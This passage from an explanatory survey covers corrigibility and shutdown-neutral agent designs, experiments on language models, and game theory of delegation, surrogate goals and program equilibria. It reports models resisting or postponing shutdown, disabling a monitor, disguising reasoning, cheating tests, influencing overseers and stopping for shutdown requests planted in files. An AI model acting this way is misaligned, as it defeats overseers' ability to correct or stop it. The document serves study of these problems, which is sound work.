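|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent, which has preferences only between same-length trajectories, compares the options one length at a time, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at each length. Resisting would mean giving up paperclips to make a long run more likely than a short one, though the agent has no preference between them. That would be like bribing an ice cream seller to rig a draw between flavours you don't rank. Thornley proves that such an agent always allows shutdown if it never makes sacrifices to shift probability between lengths, and if each way of resisting leaves it worse off at some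 length and better off at none. The guarantee doesn't cover resistance that requires no sacrifice.

### Objections to incomplete preferences

Thorstad doubts that the theorems show that designers need anything so unusual. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it tampered with the button. An agent that respects requests does care about tampering, just as a dog may want to eat something off the pavement and still prefer to drop it when told to. Thornley replies that designers may fail to train this reliably, since what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating the user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user. How long the agent runs before shutdown is much easier to measure. The disagreement is therefore about which disposition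 training can produce, which mathematics alone can't settle.

Hudson objects that these agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain. Thornley then derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up its utility for each length of time it might run and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose tidying up is worth 10 whether or not the agent survives the next step, while stockpiling supplies is worth 5 if it doesn't and 20 if it does. Tidying up totals 20 and stockpiling totals 25, so the agent stockpiles, even if its chance of surviving is one in a million.

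POST also covers less than corrigibility. Thornley deliberately leaves out the requirement to accept changes to the agent's goals. A POST agent that wants paperclips would presumably still resist engineers who tried to make it want staples, because the change would mean fewer paperclips for any given length of operation. It might also build a helper that isn't neutral about shutdown. But it would not spend resources hiding the helper merely to run for longer, which should make the helper easier for engineers to find.

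This agent is also indifferent to who shuts it down. An intruder who cuts the power only changes how long the agent runs, so it won't use any resources to keep the intruder out.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid, where pressing a button delays the end of the game. Cullen and colleagues extended this to neural networks and a language model. An agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and repeating a length reduces its reward. In round i, a coin of value c earns

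λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most coins the agent could collect at this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long game over the short one in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth, choosing the long game multiplies its coins by 0.9², or 0.81, and choosing the short game multiplies them by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. An agent with no memory can't alternate, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as it can.

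On new grids, agents trained with the PPO algorithm scored 0.75 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0, meaning they always chose the same game length. The more neutral agents also collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomness kept the more neutral agents from learning the training grids too closely. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 1,000 new questions about similar grids, choosing the best long game 436 times and the best short game 564 times. An ordinarily trained version chose the long game every time.

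Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't reflect the value a neutral agent gives up. In one of the example prompts, the short game offers a coin worth 2 and the long game one worth 4. A neutral agent averages 3 and an ordinary agent gets 4, yet both have perfect usefulness scores. This gap can grow without limit as the long game gets better. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They expect the loss to be smaller in realistic settings, where the agent always faces lotteries, but haven't yet tested this.

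They tested whether the training affects oversight. Across 100 prompts, the model could either influence a human overseer or leave oversight intact. Influencing the overseer brought a higher expected reward, but leaving oversight intact brought more reward at any given trajectory length. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the neutral model 47%. That is a large drop, but a POST agent that behaved as Thornley predicts would never influence the overseer. We would expect a rate near one half from a model that had only learned to pick at random between two options.

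A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports stronger results from a test in which models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. The trained models usually don't interfere with shutdown, but they still do so far too often for anyone to rely on them.

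### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into one that accepts changes. In the example, a robot heading for a target must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button off its route disables the tile. By default, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses requests. If designers ban refusal, it detours to the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back over the tile to trigger more of them.

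The transformation has three parts. Designers first let the robot refuse any request without penalty, so that a detour to the button would only waste time. They then reward each action according to the long-term value it would be predicted to have if the robot refused all requests, whether or not it does refuse. Finally, they add a small bonus for accepting a request. The robot considers only the immediate reward for its choice, and gets that reward before the action takes effect.

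Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, there is an even chance of a shutdown request on the tile, and the bonus is 0.1:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

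The robot now goes straight to the target and stops if asked. Like utility indifference, this compensates the agent for being stopped, but the robot no longer looks ahead to what the compensation might do for its later plans. Hudson proves that the new goal loses no performance as long as nobody requests a change, and that no other corrigible goal performs better. The proof has several conditions:

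- The original goal must not value its own survival for its own sake.
- An action must have the same results whatever goal the agent has, apart from any change to the goal itself.
- Blocking a request must cost something. If the button lay directly on the robot's route, the robot would have no reason to avoid it.
- The agent needs good predictions of long-term value, which in practice come from another part of the same network.

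The condition about results fails when others can inspect the agent and respond to its goal. Hudson expects this to help corrigible agents on the whole, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them. But a hostile party would also be more willing to attack the channel that carries requests to the agent.

To cover successors, designers must extend the method by penalising every action that creates an incorrigible agent. They also let the first agent refuse changes to its successors without penalty, so that it loses nothing by making them corrigible. This fills the gap in utility indifference only if designers can list the actions to penalise. Hudson suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but leaves a full definition open.

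This design separates correction from interference by having the agent accept changes only through channels that the designers have designated. The agent may block all others. In one experiment, the grid had two shutdown tiles, one designated and one not, each with its own button. The intended behaviour was to disable only the undesignated tile. Transformed agents did this at a high rate, and agents trained in other ways almost never did. Hudson acknowledges that somebody could use a designated channel to turn a beneficial agent to private ends. Because the agent judges a request by the channel it arrives through, the design protects the owner only while the owner controls that channel.

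Another experiment tested three language models with and without a description of the transformed goal in their prompt. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time without the transformed goal and 1% of the time with it. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. With the transformed goal, they still cheated 92% of the time, as their original goal required. These models were following a description of a goal, so the result doesn't establish that a trained agent would keep it.

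### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi replaces the agent's single utility function with five, ranked by priority: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. A lower objective matters only when two actions score equally on all the higher ones.

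Designers can produce such a ranking with weights if they limit what the lower objectives can contribute. Suppose the four lower objectives can add at most 10 points together, and any act of disobedience loses at least 1 point on deference. If the designers multiply the deference score by 11, disobedience loses at least 11 points, which is more than any success at the task can make up. Without a limit, a big enough reward would outweigh any fixed weight. A strict ranking without limits violates the Continuity condition of expected utility theory, because no chance of doing the task better makes up for even the smallest loss of deference.

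*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates shutdown from the task in another way. Each act consists of a task and a yes-or-no shutdown instruction, and preferences about one must not depend on preferences about the other.

Nayebi proves that his agent defers to the human in a version of the off-switch game in which the robot and the human see different things. The agent therefore no longer needs to be uncertain about its task to defer. A further result covers many steps and agents that create other agents. It allows for small errors in learning the objectives and in planning, and it limits the probability of a violation but does not rule one out.

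These guarantees cover only the agent that the designers built. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can rewrite the agent's code in any way, no general procedure can decide whether the result will ever disobey. Suppose the attacker adds an instruction to run some other program and disobey as soon as it finishes. Anyone who could tell whether the agent will ever disobey could also tell whether that program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. As with the proof by Moser and colleagues about gates, particular cases may still be easy. Nayebi also shows that people can check efficiently for violations within a fixed number of steps, but an attacker who knows that number can write an agent that waits longer before disobeying.

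Ranking obedience first also makes it more important to know whose orders count. If the agent accepts a forged order as genuine, nothing lower in the ranking can outweigh it.

### Telling an owner's request from an intruder's

Current language models have none of these designs built in, but experimenters can observe how they treat shutdown requests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later removed the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear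 instructions, and the models had no way of checking who had given those instructions.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions. The study named a trusted operator and let the models verify the operator's digital signature before deciding whether to stop. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in sessions with real developers.

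Models complied with shutdown requests much less often in a smaller set of trials with no trusted operator or signature. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance rose from 11.7% with the check to 47.5% without it for Qwen 3.8 27B, and from zero to 23% for Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The models should have ignored these requests and kept working, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. The models that readily obeyed unsigned requests were mostly the same ones that stopped for planted requests. With only 32 planted requests per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 26 and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

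Models can still disobey a shutdown request after verifying it. In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of this looks like confusion over the available commands, since in 18.5% of the explained refusals in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose "defer" instead of "terminate". Other models delayed shutdown to finish their work. Kimi K3, for example, verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it on the grounds that its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

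## Designing preferences for their effect on other agents

The designs in the last section shape an agent's preferences so that its owner can correct it. A designer can also choose preferences for their effect on rivals or attackers who can see them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why this can help. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller could get no more than $16,000 from anyone else. Before they bargain, the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the contract. At a price of $18,000 he would now lose $3,000 instead of gaining $2,000, so he will refuse, and the seller can get no more than $16,000.

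The buyer gains by making some outcomes worse for himself, but only if the seller sees the bet in time and believes the buyer can't get out of it. If the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000, they can't agree on any price. Instead of betting, the buyer could send an agent who hates paying more than $16,000.

### A manager who likes output

John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), applied this idea to companies. They showed that owners who care only about profit can earn more by hiring managers who also care about something else.

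Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose their output at the same time. The profit on each unit is 12 minus total output. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the first earns q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂), and its most profitable output is (12 − q₂)/2. When both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Now let the first owner hire an agent whose utility is the firm's profit plus a bonus of w for every unit it makes. The agent's best output is (12 + w − q₂)/2. The rival sees the bonus, expects the agent to produce more, and cuts its own output to keep the price from falling too far. The best bonus for the owner is 3. The agent then makes 6 units and the rival 3, so the owner earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

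The rival's owner can do the same. Each owner's best bonus is a quarter of the difference between 12 and the other's bonus, so both settle on 2.4.

| Who has an output-loving agent | Output of each firm | Price minus cost | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| One firm | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
| Both | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 | 46.08 |

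The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would prefer that they both go back to plain profit-maximisers, but an owner who drops the bonus alone earns 10.24 instead of 11.52.

The last column shows how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did. When both firms use agents that like output, the firms lose a combined 8.96 and buyers gain 14.08. Whether the agents produce the desired outcome therefore depends on who desires it. The owners would prefer both agents to dislike output. A penalty of 3 per unit would cut production to 3 units each and raise profits to 18 each, at the buyers' expense. A competition authority would call that collusion. The arrangement would also be unstable, because an owner could earn 25 by getting the rival to adopt the penalty and then visibly dropping its own.

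The best way to distort an agent's preferences depends on the game. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, owners want managers who are less eager to sell. A designer who misjudges the kind of competition may therefore change an agent's preferences in the wrong direction.

The rival also has to know about the bonus. If it doesn't, it keeps making 4 units, the agent makes 5.5, and the owner earns 13.75, which is less than the 16 from plain profit-maximising. Even a rival that knows about the bonus may doubt that it will stay in place. Once the rival has cut its output to 3, the owner could secretly tell the agent to make 4.5 units and earn 20.25 instead of 18. A rival that suspects this won't cut its output. The same problem arises if a self-modifying agent can secretly go back to its owner's preferences, so this strategy requires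 the agent's goal to be stable even though it differs from the owner's.

### Which preferences survive selection

Preferences can also spread without anyone designing them, for example if developers keep copying the agents that earn the most. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modelled this in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). Agents from a large population are paired at random to play a game. Each agent acts on its own preferences, but those preferences become more or less common depending on the payoffs the agent actually earns. An outcome is stable if a small group of newcomers with other preferences can't disrupt it.

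An outcome is efficient if the agents couldn't all earn more by adopting some other common strategy. If agents can see one another's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. For example, if everyone defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, everyone earns 1. Newcomers who are indifferent among all outcomes can defect against these incumbents and cooperate with one another. They then earn 1 against incumbents, as everyone else does, but 3 when they meet one another, so their share of the population grows.

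If agents can't see one another's preferences, the newcomers can't recognise one another. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game as measured by actual payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection, because a defector who enters a population of cooperators earns 5. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also considered agents that only occasionally see one another's preferences. Even a tiny chance of this can destabilise an otherwise stable, inefficient equilibrium.

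Visible preferences help the newcomers but hurt both owners in the example of the two firms. One reason is that each owner changes a single agent that always faces the same rival, while the newcomers gain by meeting one another. Another is that the owners can choose only a bonus on output, whereas selection can act on any preferences. The efficient outcome for the two firms would be profits of 18 each, so selection might favour agents that collude against buyers. These results assume that agents can't fake their preferences. A newcomer that looked cooperative but defected would earn 5 from any agent it fooled.

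### An AI that rewrites its goals for others

Omohundro allowed that an agent might add a preference for revenge to deter attackers, but thought such cases would be rare. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that many AIs would have reason to rewrite their goals, unless they were powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Under their three conditions, the AI must expect the change to benefit it by its old utility function, care how other agents treat it, and have a utility function that those agents can at least partly see.

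The first condition can hold for promises as well as threats, because other agents respond to the utility function itself. Suppose an AI gains 10 units of utility if Alice helps it, and promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once she has helped, the AI would do better to withhold the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise and doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it loses 5 for breaking a promise, it will give her the reward. Alice then helps, and the AI gains 7 by its original utility function instead of nothing.

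A reputation for honesty could serve the same purpose, but Miller and colleagues point out that it works less well for an agent that can rewrite itself. Such an agent can cheat one partner and then make itself visibly honest to attract the next, so a bad reputation hurts it less. Other agents may also distrust an AI that could make itself honest but hasn't. Even an AI with good reasons to keep its ability to lie would then face pressure to give it up.

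For example, suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone but destroys a weak one, and the AI then loses 10 points. If the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong, it only raids the fields, and the AI loses 2. An AI that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one, and it loses 5 on average. An AI that everyone knows to be a liar can't communicate the castle's strength, so it always loses 2.

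Making an agent stubborn can backfire. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both are like this, they get nothing. This is most likely to happen if each fixes its preferences before it can see what the other has done. An AI could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but it would need a definition of blackmail. It is hard to write a rule that covers a rival who insists on $80, which looks like blackmail, but not a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment.

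### What strategic rewriting does to goal stability

An AI that makes such changes lacks goal stability, although it judges each change by its current goals, as Omohundro's argument requires. It can therefore lose its original goal through a series of changes, each of which it approves. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that values only paperclips and allies itself with one that values only thumbtacks. To gain each other's trust, both adopt a utility function that gives half weight to each product. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values.

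Suppose war would leave the allies with 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while surrender would lead to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War is worth 20 and surrender 150 under their shared utility function, so they surrender. The first AI has agreed to hate paperclips, even though war scores higher under its original utility function.

Miller and colleagues suggest that when the AI first changes its goals, it could also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that is worse by its original utility function. It would then refuse the third AI's demand. This safeguard must not make the first change easier to undo, however, because the thumbtack AI would have little reason to trust an ally whose fondness for thumbtacks could soon disappear. Partners also worry that an AI could plant a hidden program before it changes, to restore its old goals later. The changed AI would have reason to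 search for that program because it has the new goals.

Competition could push the process much further. Suppose many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, any that falls slightly behind dies, and they can't agree to compete less. If an AI gets more resources by giving more weight to goals that influence other agents, any AI that keeps much weight on paperclips will die. The survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, whatever their designers wanted. Miller and colleagues present this only as a possibility. Different goals may work best in different places, and aggressive and passive agents may coexist because two aggressive ones waste their resources fighting.

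The argument is informal, and its weakest assumption is that other agents can see an AI's utility function. Miller and colleagues reply that an agent's actions usually reveal some of what it values. That seems right, but an agent trying to win trust can also choose its actions to mislead.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A designer can also use preferences to make threats less harmful. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have told his agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning $100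 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

To see who gains, suppose that if Bob leaves, Alice gains $80 and he loses $60. The advertisements would cost him $200. The agent gives in 70% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat if it refuses.

| Threat | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile advertisements | 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = $26 | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = $102 |
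| Burning $100 | 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = $26 | 0.7 × 60 = $42 |

A surrogate goal leaves Bob better off and Alice no worse off, and it avoids the problems with two alternatives. If Bob made an agent that never gives in, Alice would lose her $26 and might try to commit herself to attacking anyway. If he offered her money to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how likely she was to threaten him.

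It works only if the surrogate threat takes Alice as much money and effort to carry out as the original one, with the same legal risk. If burning money is easier or less risky for her than attacking Bob, she may make more threats. The agent must also give in to both threats equally often, and Alice must believe that it will.

Even then, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to running advertisements. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. If it gave in to the threat of advertisements only 65% of the time, Alice would expect $17 from that threat and would threaten to burn the money instead. But if she doesn't notice or understand the surrogate goal, Bob has changed how his agent handles real threats for no benefit.

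The surrogate goal also needs goal stability. An agent that judges changes to its goals by Bob's interests alone will drop the surrogate goal as soon as Alice makes the threat, because burnt money doesn't hurt Bob. If she foresees this, she will go back to the advertisements. The agent must therefore care about the surrogate goal itself.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn as much money as spreading them would cost. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often the model gave in to each threat.

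Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. A more reliable method used three separate prompts. The first asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, the second asked it to translate any such threat into the ordinary one, and the third asked for a response to the translation. The third prompt didn't mention the threat to burn money, so the harmlessness of that threat couldn't affect the response. Training a model on examples was slightly better at making its responses to surrogate threats match those to ordinary threats, but had more side effects. In situations with no threat, training changed how often models acted to stop money from burning by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-prompt method.

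These results show that designers can produce the behaviour in simple cases. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse, while real agents have more options. For example, Bob's agent might answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment also didn't include an Alice deciding whether to believe the agent and which threat to make.

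### Improving a game without predicting it

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who send representatives to play for them. The players can jointly tell the representatives to use only some of their strategies and to value outcomes differently than the players do.

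The word "safe" matters when players disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how the drivers can still reach an agreement.

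In their version, player 2 can also concede. If player 1 dares and player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 would never choose this, because swerving always gives it more than 0, but the total of 8 is higher than in any outcome the players would otherwise reach. The players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and to let the two notes determine what they do in the real game and what player 1 pays player 2.

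| Notes (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery: both dare (5/12) or both swerve (7/12) |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The same, but player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The same, but player 1 pays 4 |

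Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This changes only the zero and unit of each player's utility scale, so the two games are strategically equivalent. For example, both have an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6. Each player's expected payoff in that equilibrium is 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the new one. A player who expects to get its way still expects a payoff of 5, so it has no reason to refuse the change.

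The argument assumes that players ignore options that are always worse than another, and that they play strategically identical games in the same way. The second assumption is less likely to hold for real agents. Someone who doesn't maximise expected utility might dare more often when a crash would lose them 2 instead of 9. Language models may be even less consistent. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones.

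The players must also go through with the bad outcomes. If both write "dare", they have to hold a lottery that may end in a crash, even though by then both would rather swerve. Without some way to enforce the agreement, they would expect to back out, so writing "dare" would be less risky than in the original game.

### Making the promises believable

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that changing a representative's utility function has a further weakness. The other side must be able to see much of how the representative makes decisions. This may be possible for some software, but not when people make the decisions in their heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, as with the notes above. A court could enforce such a promise, or players might keep it to protect their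 reputations.

In the simplest kind of safe improvement, players promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise would give a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known fast method works for every game. But if all players can prove what they would have done without an agreement, a safe improvement exists whenever the original game could end in an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé do something similar in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), with programs that read one another's code and renegotiate after a bad result.

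To find out how often these methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Changing the representatives' utility functions gave a safe improvement in 6.4% of the games. Notes without payments did so in 9.0%, and notes with payments in 46.3%. The last figure is for players who can transfer utility without loss and never run out of it. In 71% of the games where notes with payments helped, they could benefit only one player, so the other had nothing to gain by agreeing. The rates may also be different in the disputes that real agents have, because the payoffs in these games were random.

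Players can sometimes gain by bringing in an outsider. In Chicken without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the players can't help. But they can sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they avoid the real crash, share 6 and pay out 24, so each still gets −9. A buyer who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 will pay up to 24 × 1/36, or two thirds of a unit, for the contract, and the players keep that whatever happens. This works only if the buyer can't influence the players, because the buyer profits when both dare.

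Players may still disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. This happened in about 3% of the random games that changed utility functions could improve and 18% of those that notes with payments could improve, since payments give the players more to disagree about. If they can't agree, they play the original game.

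## Programs that read each other's source code

A bonus or a surrogate goal helps an agent only if the other side can see it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied the extreme case, in which each side can read the other's whole program before acting. In a program game, each player of an ordinary game submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move, and the players get the ordinary game's payoffs for those two moves. The rules also have to cover a program that never stops, for example by counting it as defecting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to J. V. Howard in 1988, and Preston McAfee had described a similar program in 1984.

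The examples below use the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

### Cooperating only with a copy

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each proposed a program now known as CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This makes cooperation possible in a single round, unlike in the ordinary game, because a player who changes its program also changes the opponent's move.

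CliqueBot is fragile, though. If one programmer adds a space, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that a population of such programs would split into hostile cliques. A list of acceptable programs would help only with programs the designers had thought of. The problem is worse for an agent that improves its own code, because any upgrade would end its cooperation with agents that hadn't made the same one.

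A program could instead run the opponent's code and copy its move. But if both players submit such a program, each run of one starts a run of the other, and neither ever finishes.

### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

FairBot avoids the endless loop by reasoning about the opponent instead of running it. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

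It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle for agents that wanted to trust their successors. Let A be the statement "the first program cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second program cooperates with the first". The proof, as Barasz and colleagues set it out, runs as follows:

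1. The first program cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable. Peano arithmetic can establish both facts from the code.
2. It therefore proves "if A and B are each provable, then A and B are both true".
3. A proof of the combined statement "A and B" also gives a proof of each half. So Peano arithmetic proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are each provable".
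4. Steps 2 and 3 together give "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are both true".
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

The proof depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. They also cooperate if they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that those systems have enough in common.

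Each program defects only if it finds no proof that the other cooperates, so two programs that found no proof would both defect. The same argument can't be used to show that they will defect, because Peano arithmetic would have to prove "if it is provable that the other program defects, then I defect". This is true only if there isn't also a proof that the other program cooperates, which requires Peano arithmetic to be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

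FairBot isn't quite a program, because no computer can search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch studied a version that considers only proofs up to some length k, later called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Two copies defect if k is too small for any proof to fit, but Critch showed that they cooperate once k is large enough. One might expect them to defect for every k, because each would have to prove that the other proves that it proves something, and so on without end, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem avoids this regress.

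### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, since many things that aren't agents could play the part of CooperateBot. For example, a cold virus "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something deadlier, whatever the host does, but that is no reason for the host to infect other people in return.

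PrudentBot therefore adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, and no program can exploit it.

PrudentBot's second test needs stronger axioms than its first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so PrudentBot adds that assumption for the second test only.

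No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

### Simulating the opponent most of the time

Proof-based programs may be of little use to real AI systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) describes a program that simulates its opponent without getting stuck in an endless loop of simulations. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies the opponent's move.

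If both players submit this program, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the average chain has 1/ε runs, or ten when ε = 0.1. The last run returns "cooperate" and every earlier run copies it, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Suppose one player submits DefectBot instead. The simulating program cooperates with probability ε, which gives the defector 5, and otherwise copies the defection, which gives it 1. The defector expects

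5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

It would have received 3 by submitting the simulating program, so it gains nothing as long as 1 + 4ε ≤ 3, that is, ε ≤ 1/2.

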